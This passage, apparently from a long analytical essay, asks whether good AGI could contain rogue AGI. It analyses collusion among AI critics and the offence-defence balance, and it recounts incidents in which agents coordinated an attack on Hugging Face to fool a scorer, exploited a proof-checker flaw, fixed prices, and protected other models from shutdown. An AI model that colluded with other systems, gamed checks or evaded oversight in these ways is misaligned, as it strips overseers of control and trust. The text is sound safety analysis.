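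| Repetition | they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | each decision stands alone and they see little | a fixed model with no memory of earlier jobs gives stable results |
| Knowledge | they all know these circumstances | they lack shared knowledge of their situation | developers train each system on what its task needs |

Repeated interaction lets AI systems reward and punish each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that collusion can be an equilibrium in repeated games, meaning that no player gains by abandoning it alone. Suppose two AI systems inspect each other's work, and each gains 10 points a round if both overlook faults. A system that reports the other gains 15 points in that round, but the other then retaliates, and it gains only 4 in every later round. If they interact only once, reporting gains more points. If each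 round has a probability *d* of being followed by another, a system gains an average total of 10/(1 − *d*) points if both keep overlooking faults and 15 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*) if it reports the other in the first round. Overlooking faults then gains more whenever *d* is above 5/11, or about 45 per cent.

The benefit of having many critics depends heavily on how different they are. Suppose an AI gives a deceptive answer, and each of 20 critics has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If the critics are independent, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If all 20 are copies that behave alike, the chance is 90 per cent. If they are five copies each of four independent models, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. These figures are the same whether the copies keep quiet out of loyalty or because they all miss the same thing.

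These odds also affect whether a selfish system would try. The risk would be worth taking against 20 independent critics only if the system stood to gain about seven times as much from success as it would lose from exposure, whereas a gain of a ninth of the possible loss would be enough against 20 identical copies.

One reader objected in 2022 that copies of the same system might have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that people should often count copies as a single source, but thought some precautions would still work. Engineers can stop copies from passing on new information and deny them a shared clock so they can't coordinate the timing of their actions. They can also restart a stored copy repeatedly from the same point, change its circumstances slightly, and see whether its answers change. A deceptive system might then be unable to tell which run had real consequences.

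Another reader pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup in a large one. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people. Whether having more AI systems helps depends on his second condition. Each additional critic makes a deception riskier if one honest critic can stop it, but if a plot needs only 50 helpers, they are easier to find among a thousand systems than among sixty.

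Drexler's original argument was about systems that answer questions. In the 2025 version he added a short note that answers may include plans, which makes the argument considerably harder to defend. A critic can check a mathematical proof immediately, but nobody knows whether a ten-year plan for national defence is sound until much of it has been carried out. The systems that carry it out also act repeatedly and see one another's results, so the fifth condition no longer favours the defenders.

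### Twenty entities much smarter than people

Yudkowsky gave what he called the standard argument against Drexler. He described twenty entities much smarter than humans, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He thought it took "a certain hubris" to imagine that people could get the entities to choose betrayal. Each entity could imagine the range of minds the others might have, estimate how likely those minds were to cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate was high enough, without needing a brilliant trick or a secret channel.

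In his view, people could not join this bargain because they can't predict how such an AI thinks. If they could predict this, they wouldn't need twenty AIs watching each other, because they could negotiate with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

If Yudkowsky is right, several of Drexler's conditions give little protection. Restricting messages between AI systems wouldn't stop them from colluding if they could work out each other's decisions without communicating, and they could collude even on a decision that happens only once.

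Drexler replied that this was not an argument against what he had proposed. He wanted explicit assumptions and "something like a theorem" before anyone dismissed a promising approach. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a traitor, just as some possible set would be devoted to humanity, but he doubted that developers could produce the set they wanted with present training methods.

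Drexler had also considered the worst case, in which isolated systems have dangerous goals and infer that others like themselves exist. He argued that they would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including some that people had set up to catch them, and would see that a plot was risky. Arithmetic supports this if one refusal is enough to ruin the plot. If a system is 95 per cent sure that each of the 19 others will cooperate, and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them will is only 38 per cent. At 99 per cent, it is 83 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if the systems can predict one another extremely well. Copies could probably do this, but systems with different training and information would find it much harder.

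The argument that AI systems would collude also assumes that they have goals collusion would advance. Drexler preferred to describe systems that perform tasks "at a superintelligent level", because "entities" suggests minds with plans. An AI system with a bounded task, such as criticizing another system's work, gains nothing from a share of the universe's resources, though this is less reassuring now that developers train general models to act as agents.

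### Would different goals make AI systems enemies?

One participant in the 2022 argument thought that AIs with different long-term goals would be enemies. Each would want the whole universe for its own purposes, so they would be playing a constant-sum game, in which one player can gain only if another loses. Any alliance between such AIs would last only until one could overpower the other.

Another participant, with Yudkowsky's explicit agreement, replied that the game is not constant-sum while people can still switch the AIs off.

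| Outcome | AI 1 | AI 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI 2 gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each of the two AIs values winning the universe at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they get rid of people and then toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5, whereas if they expose each other and people switch both off, each gets 0. They therefore have a common interest in defeating people first, even though they want completely different things. They would be true enemies only if each hated the other's victory as much as it valued its own. The winner would then get 1 and the loser −1, so the coin toss would be worth 0 on average, and neither AI would prefer it to being switched off.

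The first participant answered that the bottom row hardly matters in the long run, because somebody will end up in control. That could be people, the participant argued, so AI 1 might just as well join them against AI 2. This answer leaves out the AIs' reason to cooperate with each other, which is that people can switch them off.

But people can use the switch to bargain as well as to threaten. If twenty AIs plot together and are equally likely to end up with the universe, each has at most a 5% chance of getting it. A selfish AI should then inform on the rest for any reliable reward worth more than 5% of what it would gain from having the universe. The more conspirators there are, the smaller the reward needs to be. This is close to Brin's plan to reward AIs for exposing each other, and it fails in two cases. An AI that would be content with a single galaxy loses little by sharing the universe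 with nineteen others, and an AI that doesn't believe people will keep their promise has no reason to come forward.

The same participant suggested that cooperation might even favour people. AIs that each share some human values have a natural reason to work together, whereas hostile AIs would do so only for convenience. Because the partly aligned AIs would probably have different faults, their compromises might be better for people than what any one of them wanted. A sceptic tried to picture this and still imagined the twenty AIs killing everyone and dividing the universe, though he might like a little of what they built.

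### Large ensembles and two-player debates

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He agrees with Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but thinks this requires careful design and a large ensemble of systems. He agrees with Yudkowsky about unconstrained games between two players, where he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent.

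His example of such a game is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Debate meets most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Each debater has only one other system to predict, which may be a copy of itself, and the two can exchange messages over many turns. Under the rules, one wins only if the other loses, which protects the judge as long as the debaters care only about winning. But if both would rather persuade the judge to give AI systems more freedom, they both prefer another outcome to an honest contest, as in the table above.

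Dalrymple would also limit what an AI's cleverness can affect. Some search programs use guesses to decide where to look first, but check every result by fixed rules. A bad guess can slow such a program but can't make it accept a wrong answer. An AI that supplies only the guesses has very little opportunity to coordinate with other AIs or gain power. This is probably the safest way to use an untrusted system, and it can help with designing chips or proving that software is secure. It helps much less with judging whether a foreign government is preparing an attack, because nobody can write down the rules for checking the answer.

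### Where nobody sets the conditions

Drexler and Dalrymple both envision carefully designed systems. Outside such a system, nobody decides how many AIs take part or which of them can communicate. Agents with internet access can usually find a way to contact each other, and because many are built on the same few foundation models, they start with much knowledge in common.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety properties of single agents often fail to carry over to groups, and that misalignment may appear when many instances of a model act together. In one of the incidents behind these lessons, a hacking group got around a model's safeguards by dividing a campaign among several agents, without the agents colluding.

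The July attack is the largest known case of AI agents cooperating against their developer's wishes. The roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues found that once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents already active on the message board took part. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they shared an interest in fooling the scorer.

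The agents quickly organised themselves. Some assigned tasks, and others recruited volunteers for risky experiments. When impersonation became a concern, some adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had sent a message. They also made mistakes, overwrote each other's work and complained about it.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another carried on but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Agents far more typically behaved like one that admitted the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

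No agent told a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it, and none of them looked for a way. Others reported their concerns to the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in at Hugging Face by its agents until a week later.

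Only one of Drexler's six conditions against collusion, a large number of agents, was clearly present, and it did not help because the attack could go ahead without the agents that refused. The agents were far from diverse, since about 95 per cent were instances of one internal research model and all had the same kind of task. They worked for days and could watch each other's progress. They had read the same paper about the test and pooled what they learned. OpenAI had intended to prevent them from communicating but failed.

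The incident is therefore not a fair test of Drexler's design, which would have included different models assigned to find faults. It is stronger evidence against two of his assumptions. The first is that developers can control what information reaches their systems, which OpenAI could not do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar, earlier case in June, when agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and ways round their restrictions. The second assumption is that ordinary engineering will favour diversity and short, separate decisions, but OpenAI evidently found it convenient to run thousands of similar agents for days.

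### Agents that did object

A Google DeepMind experiment began more encouragingly. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. The agents could write to a public board, message each other privately and read every successful proof in a shared library. They had solved 37 problems in about an hour when one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Within 27 minutes, the program had accepted fake proofs for the other 34.

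Clark reports that nine agents used the flaw readily and five more gave in after hesitating. Another 24 refused and protested, while 62 never noticed. So most of the agents that knew about the cheating opposed it, although all 100 were the same model. One stopped working until the organisers restored honest rules, another denounced the cheating on the public board, and several proposed repairs to the checker. Copies do not always behave alike, so 20 copies in the earlier example might do somewhat better than a single critic.

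The protests still failed, because nobody was reading the complaints as they came in and the honest agents could not remove a fake proof or punish a cheat. Drexler's second condition, that one refusal ruins the plot, requires somebody to hear the refusal and act on it. The incident is also a problem for Dalrymple's approach, because the fixed rules meant to make cleverness harmless had a loophole. The technology site tbreak describes the program as a lightweight proof checker, and a stricter one might have rejected the fake proofs.

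The agents' incentives may explain part of the difference between the two incidents. In DeepMind's test, a solved problem disappeared from the list, so each fake proof left the honest agents with one fewer problem to solve. In July, a successful trick would have helped everyone on the message board. This fits Brin's view that AIs will report offences when they are rivals, but the same competition led five agents to give in. The models and instructions also differed. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that DeepMind's test is a case study rather than a benchmark.

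Competition did not stop AI systems from colluding in a test of business skills either. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, on a simulated market in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". The sellers dealt with each other repeatedly and could talk freely, two of the conditions on Drexler's first list.

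Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on something closer to a guard's job. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports their finding that an AI supervisor may not assess another AI accurately if it thinks a bad review could get that AI shut down. Drexler's sixth condition suggests a partial remedy, in which a critic judges a piece of work without learning who produced it or what will happen to the producer. This would be difficult when guarding against rogue AI, because a guard can hardly do its job without knowing that it is hunting an AI that people want to destroy.

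Present agents still have a limited ability to collude. Anthropic finds that they work well with other agents when they can treat them as tools, with defined requests and replies, but struggle when they have to treat them as long-lived equals with their own goals. Drexler's services need the first kind of cooperation, which leaves relatively little room for collusion. The second kind would be more useful for colluding, but companies that want teams of agents to run long projects also have good reasons to improve it.

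Paglieri and his colleagues recommend giving agents official channels that people and other agents can audit, and ways to dispute results and penalize offenders. Drexler would keep channels few and narrow. Developers could do both, since a few official channels are easier to watch than many improvised ones. Agents with a permitted way to talk may also have less reason to look for another.

Such measures apply only to the guards, not to the rogue AGI they are supposed to stop. It may try to recruit them, and if it began as a stolen copy of a leading model, some guards may be instances of the same model. Defenders would want guards from several developers, including some that had no part in making the rogue system. But few developers build the strongest models, so by the earlier figures, a government is more likely to get the protection of four independent critics than of twenty.

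## Whether greater resources and better defences are enough

Even good AGI that never betrays anyone can lose to a rogue system. Most people who hope good AGI will keep bad AGI in check expect it to win because it will have far more computers, money and helpers. Altman, LeCun and Drexler all rely on this in different ways. Such an advantage helps a lot when both sides want to own the same things, but much less when the attacker only wants to destroy them.

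### Ninety-nine to one

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives the most careful argument for relying on a majority of resources. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, people with similar resources have an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, as they can with savings. This matters because people don't yet know what they want in the very long run.

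The name comes from game theory. In some board games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player can't have a sure way to win. If they did, the first player could make any move and then use the same method.

Suppose a bad AGI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with good AGI control the other 99 per cent. The people can be thought of as 99 groups, each with as much as the bad AGI. If the assumption holds, each group can do as well as the bad AGI by using its own version of the bad AGI's strategy. All hundred players should then expect an equal share of the influence, so the 99 groups should together expect 99 per cent. Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, had already made this argument, and Christiano wanted to examine its assumptions.

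The 99 per cent is an average that could describe very different futures. The bad AGI might keep 1 per cent of the influence for ever, which people could probably live with, or it might have a 1 per cent chance of taking everything. If a new rogue system had that chance every year, people would have only about a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty years.

To copy the bad AGI's strategies, people would need AI that is both aligned and equally capable, which is the first premise of the hope. Wei Dai, a programmer known for early work on digital money, argued in reply to the essay that obedience would be a handicap even then. People make mistakes about how to get what they want, and an AI that respects their wishes will act on those mistakes. An AI with its own goals doesn't have this handicap and can exploit other people's errors. Dai added that people may fail to copy a subtle strategy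 because they can't understand it.

Christiano replied that an owner needn't give orders as narrow as "start a car company", but could ask an AI to make money and to make sure the owner stays in control of it. The AI could then draw on everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources are worth having. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier work described much more limited assistants, such as one that arranges an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of assuming narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said the limited assistants were only a step in training the final system. That answer is consistent, but people would have to trust an AI to gain power for them by methods they can't follow. Ngo had put a similar dilemma to Drexler about his AI services.

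An unaligned AI may also be more patient than people, caring only about the distant future while people want to spend much of what they have now. Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works, and Dai answered that a one-time loss could still be enormous. Christiano also worried that many people who could compete would instead hand their resources to some unaligned AI that looked like a good bargain.

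In a fight, the majority would have further handicaps. Its ninety-nine groups can quarrel with one another, a problem a single AGI doesn't have. A reckless attacker accepts risks that people would refuse. It can also run on stolen servers and pay its helpers with stolen money, which a good AGI can't do without breaking the law. The defenders have advantages that are equally hard for the attacker to copy, such as open access to banks, help from the police and some public trust. It isn't clear which side's advantages matter more. A side's share of resources predicts its share of influence only if both sides can use their resources about equally well.

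A modest difference in growth rates can eventually erase even a huge lead in resources. Suppose people start with 99 units of resources and double them every year, while a bad AGI starts with one unit and doubles it twice a year. After *t* years people have 99 × 2ᵗ units and the AGI has 4ᵗ. The two are equal when 2ᵗ = 99, which takes about 6.6 years. The AGI has about 7 per cent of the total after three years and 24 per cent after five, so defenders who watched only its share might believe for some time that they were safe. If the AGI doubled its resources only 1.1 times a year, it would need about 66 years to catch up.

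If the strategy-stealing assumption held, people would copy the AGI's faster method and the gap would stop closing. So the AGI can keep catching up only if people don't know how it grows so fast, or know but refuse to do the same. They might well refuse if the method meant consuming almost nothing or skipping safety tests. They could instead try to slow the AGI down by seizing its servers and cutting off its suppliers, if they could find them.

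### Counting computing power

Who has 99 per cent of the resources depends on what is counted. Computing power is the usual choice, since it is scarce and physical, and large data centres are hard to hide. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives reasons for caution about this measure. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

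If a bad AGI has 1 per cent of the world's computing power but gets ten times as much out of each chip as everyone else, its effective share is 10/(99 + 10), or about 9 per cent. If it gets a hundred times as much, its share is about half. Defenders who counted only chips would put its share at 1 per cent in both cases.

Kaplan's article is mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a language model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested in November that each laboratory promise not to pass certain levels of loss and other measures until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss improves with better algorithms as well as with more chips, so it should reflect ability more closely. But it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models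 skills such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

Chips still matter a great deal. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the figure below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computers to test their ideas.

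Tadepalli borrows a formula in which progress in software is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. By this formula, a side with 99 times the computing power and the same labour progresses only about eight times as fast. If AI does the labour and runs on the same chips, that side also has 99 times the labour and progresses 99 times as fast. A majority of the world's chips therefore gives a larger advantage as AI takes over more of the research.

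Computing power is probably a good measure of strength against an AGI that has escaped with a copy of a leading developer's model. Its algorithms would be no better than the defenders', and it would have few chips. Computing power is a poor measure against a secret project with better methods than anyone else's.

### When attacks cost less than defences

Taylor's argument concerns games with a fixed total, in which one player can gain only what another loses, but real attackers can also destroy things. If a bad AGI with 1 per cent of the world's resources releases a plague, each of the other 99 groups could copy that strategy, but none would want to. They need a defence, which may take far more resources than the plague. Christiano lists the fragility of human bodies and the ease of manipulating human minds among the reasons his assumption may fail. These are probably the most serious reasons,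 because people have to keep themselves alive and sane while they compete, and the bad AGI doesn't.

The offence-defence balance describes how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. Older definitions treat it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and the attacker should need $6 million to beat $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) drop the assumption that the ratio is fixed and ask how it changes as the defender spends more. They divide the defender's spending by the least an attacker must spend to expect a chosen degree of success, so a higher figure means an easier attack.

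Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in some kinds of conflict, equal growth in both sides' investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because attackers can go round it. In 1940 Germany went round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defence would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

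Their simplest model is an invasion. In the version they use as an illustration, a defender guards ten possible crossing points without knowing where the attack will come. Each point has room for only one unit of troops, and attackers lose twice as many troops as they overcome. If both sides have one unit, the defender puts a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses two-tenths of a unit and gets eight-tenths through. The same sum for larger armies gives these results:

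| Units on each side | Units that break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps in the front, and the attacker can choose where to strike. Larger armies fill the front until the attacker can no longer outnumber the defender by enough to win at any point. This growth helps the defender only because each point has room for a limited number of troops and the defender wins an equal fight.

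The middle of the table is the awkward part of this result for the hope that good AGI will keep bad AGI in check. AI will give both attackers and defenders more of nearly everything, including drones, hackers and engineers. Even if good AGI keeps the same share of the total throughout, attacks could succeed more often than before for a period. Drexler's prepared world is at the bottom of the table, where the defences have filled every gap, and the world has to pass through the middle to get there from the top.

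### A hundred software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to zero days, which are software flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defenders each independently find a fraction *p* of them. The attacker finds 100*p* flaws, and the defenders miss a fraction 1 − *p* of those, so only the attacker knows about 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws.

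| Fraction each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides improve from finding a tenth of the flaws to finding half, the number known only to the attacker nearly triples, then shrinks as they improve further. If one flaw is enough to take over the system, the last column matters more, because the attacker almost certainly succeeds even when the defenders have found nine flaws in ten. In that case the defenders are reasonably safe only near the bottom of the table.

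Greater resources help a good deal here. If the defenders find 99 per cent of 100 flaws and a weaker attacker finds 10 per cent, the attacker can expect to find only 0.1 flaws that the defenders have missed (100 × 0.1 × 0.01). A bad AGI with few chips would be in that position, as long as the defenders used their computing power to look for flaws in all the systems that matter.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI is still near the top of the table. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that tests software with automatically generated inputs. Anthropic starts the tests from roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts data, and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5. At level 5, the attacker fully controls what the program does next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 3 only once. Mythos Preview,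 a later model, reached level 5 on ten targets.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better, because they will more often have already fixed what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the discoveries of automated tools might overlap more than those of human experts. A case from 2026 suggests that they can still differ widely. Stanislav Fort, one of the people behind a tool called AISLE, says that the makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran Mythos on their code in May and found one low-severity vulnerability. After they fixed it, AISLE found six more. If all seven were there in May, Mythos found only one of them. Fort has an interest in the comparison, but the six flaws are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

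Defenders benefit from finding the same flaws as the attacker, and a copy of the attacker's model is the best available guide to those flaws, even though copies are bad at spotting one another's mistakes. Defenders would do well to search with that model and several others.

The model also leaves out new code. Suppose a company's programmers add 50 flaws a month, and its AI finds and fixes nine-tenths of the flaws present each month. The number of flaws settles at about 56 just after each month's additions, however long the search goes on. Better AI could also write cleaner code, so that fewer flaws would be added and fewer would remain. Even after a flaw is found, people may take weeks to install the fix.

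### Proving that the flaws are gone

Defenders can leave this race if they can prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program should do, and a proof that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A small program then checks each step of the proof. If the proof is sound, even a superintelligence can't find a flaw of that kind, because none exists.

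Drexler cited the seL4 kernel in 2019 as evidence that this is possible. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and seL4 has a proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires. It has only about 8,700 lines of code. Verifying them took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). At that rate, a system of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years to verify.

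AI has made such proofs easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the proofs concern the compiled code, the form a computer runs, and that the work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times as many as seL4 needed. This fits Drexler's prediction that provably secure software would be the first of the defensive capabilities to arrive.

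The guarantees are narrower than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover about 3 per cent as many entry points as Anthropic's attack tests, which used about 7,000 from the same Google programme.

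Most servers and personal computers don't use RISC-V chips. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a similar proof for the much more common x86 design, which is harder to model. The proof covers the behaviour of a whole Linux process, but so far only for one program.

A program can also run without crashing and still do something disastrous, such as sending one customer's files to another. Such a logic bug breaks a rule about how the software should behave, often one that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Defenders therefore mostly have to search for them. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of doing this with language models, and the simplest worked best.

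Google DeepMind has proved something closer to what users care about. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the code behind the messaging service Signal. The proofs cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. A proof checker can check the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, but somebody has to make sure that the 26,000 or so lines of specifications and definitions behind them are right.

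Verification engineers now worry most about those trusted lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checker can't verify that the mathematical model matches the real program, or that the specification expresses what people want. They describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how etcd, a data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially a textbook version of the method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

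In another of their examples, researchers gave an AI a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The AI translated the statement into formal language but specified that *x* was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. An untrustworthy service could leave a hole in Drexler's defences in the same way, and the proof checker would not detect it.

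Mistakes of this kind have already turned up in announced successes. In October 2025, Succinct Labs and a partner announced that they had joined forces to formally verify all the core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer has run a program correctly. A later review by Cody Gunton found that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts, and described known limitations and recently discovered gaps. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean so many different things.

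Even a perfect proof covers only the program. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen passwords and keys, and a verified program will still give access to anyone with the right key. Verification is nonetheless the best evidence for the third premise. Defenders can use large amounts of computing power to build protection that doesn't weaken as attackers become cleverer, and they can start with the small programs that protect everything else.

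### Disease, missiles and persuasion

Software favours defenders unusually strongly because a fix costs almost nothing to copy. With an engineered disease, the attacker has that advantage, because they have to cause only the first infections and the disease then copies itself.

Partial defences can also fail to stop an outbreak. If each infected person would infect *R* others, the outbreak shrinks only when defences prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections. That threshold is two-thirds if *R* is 3 and nine-tenths if *R* is 10. Filters that prevented half of the infections would slow both outbreaks but not stop them. As with the wall, most of the benefit comes when the defences are nearly complete.

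But once the defences are complete, they work against many attacks at once. Suppose, to invent some figures, that an attack costs $1 million and that filters for the world's public buildings cost $100 billion. That is 100,000 times what the attacker spends, a much higher ratio than the majority's 99 to 1, but it is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An attacker who spent ten times as much would also not get ten times as many germs through a good filter. For cheap attacks of this sort, the ratio of costs matters less than whether people can afford the whole defence and build it before they need it. The main technical worry is a disease that spreads in a way the filters don't cover.

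Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is unlikely to show the pattern in which growth eventually favours the defender, although defence against swarms of drones might. Attackers can run out of room for more troops on a front, but they can always aim another missile at the same city. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, the defenders need seven for every missile to keep the chance that it gets through below 1 per cent. Against 100 missiles they would fire up to 700 interceptors, and there would still be roughly an even chance that at least one missile got through.

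Good AGIs with a 99-to-1 majority could pay for seven interceptors per missile, but a bad AGI needn't build any missiles, because governments already own thousands of nuclear weapons. Those governments deter each other because none can reliably destroy another's whole arsenal before it fires back. Deterrence doesn't restrain an AI that has no cities to lose and can deceive one government into attacking another. The useful defences are secure command systems and officers who are hard to fool, which makes much of the nuclear problem a matter of software and persuasion.

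Resources probably help least against persuasion. Engineers can't patch people as they patch software, and nobody can prove that an official will never believe a lie. An attacker can also keep trying. If only one employee in a thousand would do what an AI asked, an AI that approached 10,000 of them would almost certainly find one. A good AGI can't simply manipulate people too, even for their own good, because it would then no longer be reliably serving them.

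The best protection may be old-fashioned rules that stop one person from authorising a dangerous action alone. If every such action needs the consent of two people who judge independently, the chance that an AI could manipulate both members of a given pair falls to one in a million, and the chance that it could manipulate at least one of 5,000 such pairs is about half a per cent. The rule loses much of its value if the AI can get one member of the pair to persuade the other. LeCun's idea of an AI assistant that screens its owner's messages would help too, although the assistant itself would be well placed to manipulate its owner.

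Defenders often describe their defences as layers, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If three independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But this works only if every attack has to pass through all the layers. Software, disease, nuclear weapons and persuasion are largely separate routes to a catastrophe, and an attacker can choose among them. If the defenders stop 99.9 per cent of attacks on three routes and 90 per cent on the fourth, a sensible attacker will take the fourth and succeed one time in ten.

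The attacker's freedom to choose also weakens the defenders' advantage in resources. An attacker can put its whole budget into one kind of attack, while defenders who don't know which kind to expect have to prepare for all of them. If there are five kinds, and each costs 20 times as much to stop as to launch, the defenders need 100 times the attacker's budget, so an advantage of 99 to 1 would be slightly too small.

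## What human oversight costs in speed

An advantage of 99 to 1 in computing power is worth much less if the defenders' machines spend most of the day waiting for permission. People who want to be sure that their AGI is good will want to check its work, which takes time, while a rogue AGI can act without waiting for a supervisor.

### Slower to improve, slower to respond

Oversight could slow the defenders down in two ways. Over months or years, their AI might improve more slowly than unsupervised AI, until the unsupervised AI is stronger. And during an attack, when minutes or hours may matter, their AI might react too slowly.

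A reader discussing Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report expected aligned AI to progress more slowly than unaligned AI, however it was aligned, because it has a more complicated goal and human oversight takes time. The reader thought Drexler's services might still stay ahead if they arrived early enough. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo predicts that unified agents will eventually overtake groups of services, because the agents will have a more efficient internal structure and put more effort into improving themselves. He also expects companies to take people out of the process for efficiency, and gives the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice.

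Another participant in the discussion suspected that an "AI police" made of services would be less effective than one made of agents. The reply was that checking surveillance data for broken rules is a bounded job that people are already automating. It was less clear how bounded services would deal with a threat that had slipped past the surveillance, when defenders have the least time.

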